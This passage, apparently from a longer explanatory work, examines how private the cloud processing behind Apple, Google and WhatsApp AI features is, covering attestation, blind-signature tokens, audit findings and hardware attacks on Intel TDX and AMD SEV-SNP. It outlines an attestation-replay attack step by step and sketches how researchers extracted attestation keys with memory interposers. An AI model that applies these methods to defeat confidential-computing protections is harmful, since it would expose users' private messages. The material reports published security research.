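Police usually have to seize a device to get the chats stored on it, so its owner is likely to find out and can hire a lawyer. If a provider stores the chats, it can hand them over while a court order forbids it to tell the user.

A woman who fears her husband more than the police may be better off with a hosted assistant. She could use it in a private browser window, through an account he doesn't know about, and sign out afterwards. OpenAI would have the conversation, but there would be much less for her husband to find on their shared laptop.

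## Encrypted cloud processing at Apple, Google and WhatsApp

A phone cannot run the largest models, so some requests have to go to a data center. Apple, Google and Meta now process some of these requests inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated parts of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the company operating the machine. The user's device can request an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software it is running, and send nothing if that software is not what the device expects.

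### One request through Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices. Suppose the woman who asked about her lease gets a long e-mail from her lawyer and tells her iPhone to summarize it. As Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found, Apple's software can proofread text on the device but uses PCC to summarize an e-mail. The request goes through six steps:

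1. The phone identifies itself to Apple and receives a long-lived token, which shows that it may use PCC.
2. It uses that token to get a batch of one-time tokens. This exchange passes through a relay, a server run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. The phone checks attestations from PCC machines against a public log of approved software.
4. It encrypts the e-mail and the long-lived token so that only approved machines can read them, attaches a one-time token, and sends everything through the relay.
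5. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request to a machine, which decrypts the e-mail and writes the summary.
6. The machine returns the summary in encrypted form and deletes the e-mail.

The relay receives the woman's internet address but cannot read the e-mail. Apple can tell that the request is legitimate but should not learn who sent it.

Apple knows which phone it is dealing with in the first step, so it has to sign the token without being able to recognize it later. It does this with a blind signature. The phone disguises the token, Apple signs the disguised version, and the phone removes the disguise. In a toy example, Apple publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. The phone's token is 5 and its random disguise is 2. Each result is the remainder after division by 33:

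disguised token = 5 × 2³ → 7

Apple's signature on it = 7⁷ → 28

signature without the disguise = 28 ÷ 2 = 14

Anyone can check the signature, 14, by cubing it and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original token. Apple has seen only 7 and 28, so it cannot connect the finished token with this phone. Real keys have hundreds of digits.

The tokens do not hide a name that appears in the e-mail itself, and the machine that writes the summary has to process the e-mail unencrypted. Encryption also can't ensure that the machine deletes the e-mail afterward. That depends on PCC's software, which is why the phone checks the software against the public log.

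The phone does not tell its owner when it uses PCC, and the owner cannot restrict Apple Intelligence to on-device processing. Dittmar and colleagues write that turning on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's e-mails to PCC. That seems too strong, since their own table shows that the automatic previews in Mail stay on the device.

### Apple's five requirements and the move to Google Cloud

Apple sets five requirements for PCC.

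| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The machine uses the data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, so users do not depend on company policy alone |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way in, even to repair a fault |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the system broadly |
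| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can check that the machines run the published software |

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. Apple then extended it to Google Cloud, as its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains. The new machines combine NVIDIA graphics chips, Google's Titan security chip and Intel processors with TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. They run models that Apple built using the technology behind Google's Gemini, and they handle the most demanding tasks, such as using tools on the user's behalf. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only what Apple has approved.

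The change partly answers a common criticism. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, objects that Apple both runs the original service and vouches for the hardware, so users have to trust the company the system is supposed to protect them from. On Google Cloud, at least two independent vendors have to vouch for any component that could leak user data. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the machines in use, which is meant to make it harder to slip in tampered hardware.

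However, the machines are now in another company's buildings, and researchers have broken Intel's TDX more than once. Apple says it does not rely on TDX alone. It isolates the code that first reads incoming network data in its own process, restarts shared software often, and keeps the keys in a separate virtual machine. Apple also wrote that the new system would reach full protection gradually during a summer preview, so early requests may have had weaker protection than its general description suggests.

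### What the reverse-engineering study found

Apple publishes the compiled programs that run on PCC and part of their source code, but outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from source to confirm that the two match. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices and found a way to send PCC their own requests. They found that the devices followed Apple's published protocol and that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests, as expected if the machines keep nothing. This is only weak evidence of deletion, because a machine that secretly saved copies could give the same answers.

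Apple's servers checked tokens less strictly than the company's documentation described. A one-time token worked between two and five times. The servers accepted a one-time token from one Mac paired with a long-lived token from another, and they did not check the signature on the long-lived token. These flaws could help someone overuse the service, but they do not expose anyone's e-mail.

Another finding has more to do with privacy. Each one-time token includes a number that the phone calculates from its long-lived token and a random value:

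number = SHA-256(long-lived token joined to random value)

SHA-256 turns any data into a fixed-length fingerprint. Someone who has both tokens and the random value can confirm that the tokens belong together, and so group requests from the same phone. Only the machine that processes a request receives all three. That machine could group the requests it handles even without this check, because the long-lived token stays the same across requests. An intruder who controlled many PCC machines could therefore build a history for one phone, and a single e-mail with a name in it would identify the owner.

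Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

The study also found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 16.7 to 22.8% higher than PCC's model on a standard test of general knowledge. A new PCC model was announced in January 2026, but the model in use did not change during the tests, which ended in early March, so the gap may be smaller now. Quality affects privacy too, because a user who gets a poor summary from PCC may paste the lawyer's e-mail into ChatGPT instead.

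### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. A Pixel phone sends its request through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly to servers protected by AMD's TEE for virtual machines, SEV-SNP. The servers pass the request to Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

An Apple device checks the servers' attestations itself, while Google's phones rely more on Google for this. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts the request only for a server with a valid authorization, which another Google system, Borg Prime, issues after checking the server's attestation.

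Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on the project. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes their review of the overall architecture, the encrypted connections, the relay and the handling of crashes. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD platform, so it gives no evidence on whether someone with access to a server could defeat the processor's protection.

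The consultants found that an attacker might be able to identify users by comparing when requests entered and left the relay. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that the number of people using the system at once makes it difficult to match requests to users. The consultants also had to take some claims on trust. For example, Google demonstrated over a shared screen that a crash produced no copy of the memory, but the consultants could not confirm that user data never reached programs outside the review.

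Anderson and colleagues mainly conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google could make Borg Prime authorize an altered server that sent copies of requests elsewhere. The researchers consider this unavoidable because the company that designs the chips can always add a way to get data out. A government with power over Google might therefore try to compel it to extract data.

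Public checks would make such a change riskier for Google. When the system launched, Google published fingerprints of its server programs but not the programs themselves. Outsiders could see that a program had changed, but not what the new version did. Google said it planned to let experts inspect the attestations and more of the code.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing and the replayable attestation

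WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so Meta cannot read messages on its servers. Private Processing lets users ask for AI features, such as a summary of unread messages, without letting Meta read the messages. The phone sends them to a trusted execution environment (TEE) built on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Cloudflare keeps the public log of approved software and Fastly runs the relay, according to NCC Group (2025).

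Meta hired a second firm, Trail of Bits, to review the system before launch. Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025 (Trail of Bits, 2026). *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports that they found 28 problems, eight of high severity. Meta fixed 16 of them before launch, partly fixed four, and chose to leave the other eight, which the auditors rated low severity or informational.

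Several of the serious flaws arose because the software fingerprint in an attestation did not cover some of the settings that the machine loaded. A malicious Meta employee could have used one of those settings to load a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.

Another flaw made attestations reusable, because nothing in one showed when the machine had produced it. An attack would have worked like this:

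1. The attacker breaks into one protected machine, once, and copies its attestation and the secret key for its encrypted connections.
2. Meta repairs the machine.
3. The attacker sets up a server somewhere else and diverts WhatsApp users' connections to it.
4. A phone asks for an attestation and the server sends the copy. The phone finds a genuine hardware signature and approved software.
5. The phone sends its messages, and the attacker decrypts them with the copied key.

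A break-in lasting minutes could have exposed messages for months. Meta fixed the flaw by making each attestation include a random 256-bit number that the phone generates for that connection. A copied attestation contains an old number, so the phone rejects it. An accidental match is practically impossible with a number that long.

But a fresh number does not prove that the phone is connected to the machine that produced the attestation. In slides from April, Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, showed how an attacker between the phone and the server could pass the phone's number to a genuine machine, collect a new attestation and hand it back. The phone then has valid evidence about one machine while it sends its data to another. Sardar and two colleagues had told an internet standards group in January that Meta's system was among those vulnerable, according to *TLS and TEEs*, an account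 from another affected project. They tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection and found that none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

The SC Media headline overstates the problem. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of designing the connection, not the hardware or attestation in general. Anjuna sells products in this field, but the distinction seems right. The vulnerable designs attest while the phone and server are still setting up their connection. Trail of Bits had recommended attesting afterwards, using a value calculated from the whole setup. An attacker also has to divert the phone's connection first, and no such attack on WhatsApp users appears to have been publicly reported.

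### Attacks on the processors

Attestation provides little assurance if someone can extract the processor's secrets. Private AI Compute and Private Processing use AMD's SEV-SNP, while PCC on Google Cloud uses Intel's TDX. Researchers have broken both technologies by inserting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory and its socket.

These processors encrypt data before it goes to memory, but in a way that always gives the same result for the same data in the same place:

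encrypted data = E(key, memory address, data)

The encryption formula contains nothing that changes over time, so an observer can see when a value repeats, and the processor will accept an old encrypted value as if it were current. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave this up when it increased the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing the weakness requires new hardware.

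Chuang and colleagues used the repetition to steal a key that Intel processors use to certify their attestations. They recorded the encrypted form of each entry in a table that the processor uses to produce signatures, then worked out the key piece by piece by watching which entries it read while signing. With the key, they could sign false attestations on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running a language model without any protection. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

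An attacker could steal a key in this way without entering Google's or Meta's data center, by buying a server with the same type of processor and extracting its key at home. The attacker could then use that key to make a fake machine look genuine. Providers can prevent this by accepting attestations only from processors they know to be in their own buildings. Apple's ledger could serve this purpose, and Trail of Bits reports that Meta had to add controls on which processors to trust.

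Those controls do not help if someone tampers with a server in the provider's building. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described such an attack. It uses a circuit board that makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker has prepared. The researchers used this on Intel's TDX, in its default mode, to switch a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode and copy its memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so if attempts are independent, an attacker who made five would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The victim's attestation did not change. TDX's stronger mode would block this attack on another customer's virtual machine, but it would not block a related attack in which attackers forge the attestation of their own virtual machine.

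| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost of parts | What researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Limited physical access to a server with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Reading and changing memory protected by Intel's SGX; also broke AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
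| DDRop, 2026 | One short visit, and control of the server's main software | $159 | Readable memory and forged attestations on Intel's TDX |
| Mior, 2026 | Control of the server's main software | None | Reading and changing memory, and forged attestations, on AMD's SEV-SNP |

The price given for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work. *Mior* (2026) is the most worrying of the four for a large service because it doesn't require physical access to the server. It describes how malicious software can redirect the processor's own security checks so that they never set up the memory protection. Two other attacks on AMD processors this year also used only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) recovered the secret from which an older AMD server processor derives its attestation keys, and *SKYFALL* recovered data from protected virtual machines.

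AMD and Intel regard the physical attacks as outside the protection they promise. AMD wrote in its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it did not plan any mitigations. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), kept to the company's earlier position. This position is defensible if customers trust whoever controls physical access to the servers. But an assistant provider that uses a TEE to show that even its own staff cannot read chats promises more than the chipmakers do.

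De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways someone might get the necessary access. A technician could install the board, or a supplier could fit it before delivery. The police or a government could also compel access, which would let an agency try to read data that the provider says it cannot hand over.

Sending each request to a random machine reduces the harm an intruder can do but does not eliminate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 10,000 machines, an intruder controls one of them, and a user sends 20 requests a day. The chance that at least one request reaches the compromised machine is about 0.2% on any day but 52% over a year. The intruder would see only a few of that user's requests, and would not know whose they were unless the text revealed it. An agency targeting one person would therefore learn little, but a thief willing to take anyone's secrets might learn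 more.

No confirmed use of these attacks against Apple's, Google's or Meta's services appears to be public.

### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the processor. It lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the user can read. With the toy key from the blind signature example, 2 encrypts to 8 and 3 encrypts to 27. A server can multiply 2 by 3 without seeing either number by multiplying 8 by 27 and taking the remainder after division by 33. The result is 18, which decrypts to 6.

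A language model needs billions of additions and multiplications for each token (a word or part of one), and homomorphic encryption makes every one of them far slower. *OpenPcc* reports that a recent system called THOR produced about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, an answer of about 300 words, or 400 tokens, would take 33 minutes. By comparison, the security steps that *OpenPcc* adds to a TEE increased the graphics chip's processing time by less than 10% in tests with a small model, not counting any slowdown from the protected hardware itself.

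Another method splits the calculation among several companies, which could read the data only by working together. Anderson and colleagues think neither method will be practical for AI in the foreseeable future. For now, anyone who wants a large model's help has to trust a hardware maker.

### Who holds the keys to an assistant's memory

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing are designed to erase a request after answering it. An assistant that remembers its user therefore needs a lasting record stored somewhere else, and securing the processing does not determine who can read that record.

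| Service | Where the lasting record is | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | The user's devices and iCloud | The user, and Apple for ordinary iCloud backups unless the user turns on Advanced Data Protection |
| Google's Gemini app | Google's servers | Google |
| Meta AI, outside Private Processing | Meta's servers | Meta |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI |
| Proton Lumo | Proton's servers, encrypted | The user |
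| Confer | Confer's servers, encrypted | The user |

Private AI Compute on a Pixel phone does not protect chats in the Gemini app, although Google runs both. WhatsApp users may wrongly assume that Private Processing protects all their conversations with Meta AI. Meta can't read the summaries that Private Processing produces, but it uses ordinary conversations with Meta AI to choose ads.

Lumo, from the Swiss encrypted e-mail company Proton, and Confer, from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, encrypt chat history with keys that the companies do not have. In Proton's published design, the server running the model decrypts each prompt to answer it, and users rely on the company's promise not to log it. Confer both encrypts the history and runs the model inside a TEE, a combination that comes closest to the end-to-end encryption of a messaging app. A court might order Proton to start recording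 a user's new prompts. Doing this secretly would be harder at Confer because the user's device checks the software.

In November 2025, OpenAI said in its public letter about the New York Times case that its long-term roadmap included client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages. It gave no date and does not appear to have launched the feature by early December 2026. Its staff still review flagged chats and refer some to the police, which they could not do if only users held the keys.

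Encrypting the history would not hide new messages from OpenAI, which would also need something like PCC to process them without being able to read them. Encryption would also create a new risk for users, who would lose the whole history if they lost every device and had no recovery key.

### The conflict with abuse monitoring

If a provider can't read chats, its staff can't review them for threats, but it can still do some monitoring. Google passes the model's answers through automatic safety filters that run inside protected hardware. Apple limits how many requests a device can make and includes the long-lived token in each request so that it could later block an abuser without identifying them. Rate limits work well against someone who floods the service, but they don't help detect a user who sends three messages about a planned shooting.

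In its 2025 letter, OpenAI proposed a compromise in which automated systems would look for problems in encrypted chats, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. This would keep staff from reading most conversations. But the system would need a way to send readable text out, and a hacker or a government could try to make it send more. Users could better judge which chats might be sent to reviewers if OpenAI published the filter's code and included it in the attestation, although people planning violence could then study the code too.

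Private messaging raises a further difficulty because when someone asks for a summary of a WhatsApp group, their phone also sends what everyone else wrote. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, argue on behalf of EFF that the problem remains even with protected hardware, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE). End-to-end encryption gives a mathematical guarantee that only the participants hold the keys. A TEE adds a machine that also reads the text, and the protection it offers depends on a chipmaker's design and a provider's code.

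### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

Every system described here also depends on ordinary cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

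Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but it too saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Several other widely used methods could still be affected, and the consequences for assistants depend on which kind is weak.

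| If the weakness is in | What an attacker could do | Would it expose data copied earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange, which sets up an encrypted connection | Read conversations passing over a network | Yes, if the attacker recorded the traffic |
| Digital signatures | Forge an attestation or pose as a provider's website | No, only later connections |
| The ciphers that scramble stored files | Read a stolen encrypted history | Yes, if the attacker has a copy |

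Someone who expects an encryption method to fail can record traffic now and decrypt it later. If 1,000 selected people each exchange 50 kilobytes of text a day with an assistant, a year of their conversations takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a small memory card. Deleting the chat from the provider's servers does not delete the recording. Encrypted connections normally use a new key each time so that a key stolen later does not decrypt old recordings, but this would not help if the attacker could calculate each key from the recorded traffic.

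The danger exists when

years the secret matters + years until the provider switches > years until an attacker can break the old method

Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought forward their switch to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. If they manage it by June, the switch is only about half a year away, and how long the information stays sensitive matters much more. The woman's plan to leave in March will be of little use to anyone in 2030. But exposing an HIV diagnosis, a journalist's source or an exile's contacts could still do harm in 20 years, so a recording made this week would be dangerous if anyone learned to break the old encryption method before then.

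Some people face less risk than this suggests, because many browsers and large websites already combine an older key exchange with a post-quantum one, and an eavesdropper would have to break both to read the conversation. A request to PCC or Private Processing is encrypted once for the relay and again for the protected machine, but the second layer helps only if it does not use the same weak method as the first. Storing chat history on the user's device does not protect traffic already sent to a hosted model. A conversation with a model that runs entirely on a laptop never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper there cannot record it.

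The first to break the old method will probably be a government or an AI company, not an ordinary thief. The two companies told the US government before the public, and on December 2 the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The agency also collects foreign intelligence, so the companies' warning could help it read other people's traffic as well as protect American networks. Nothing public suggests that it has the companies' methods or has used them this way.
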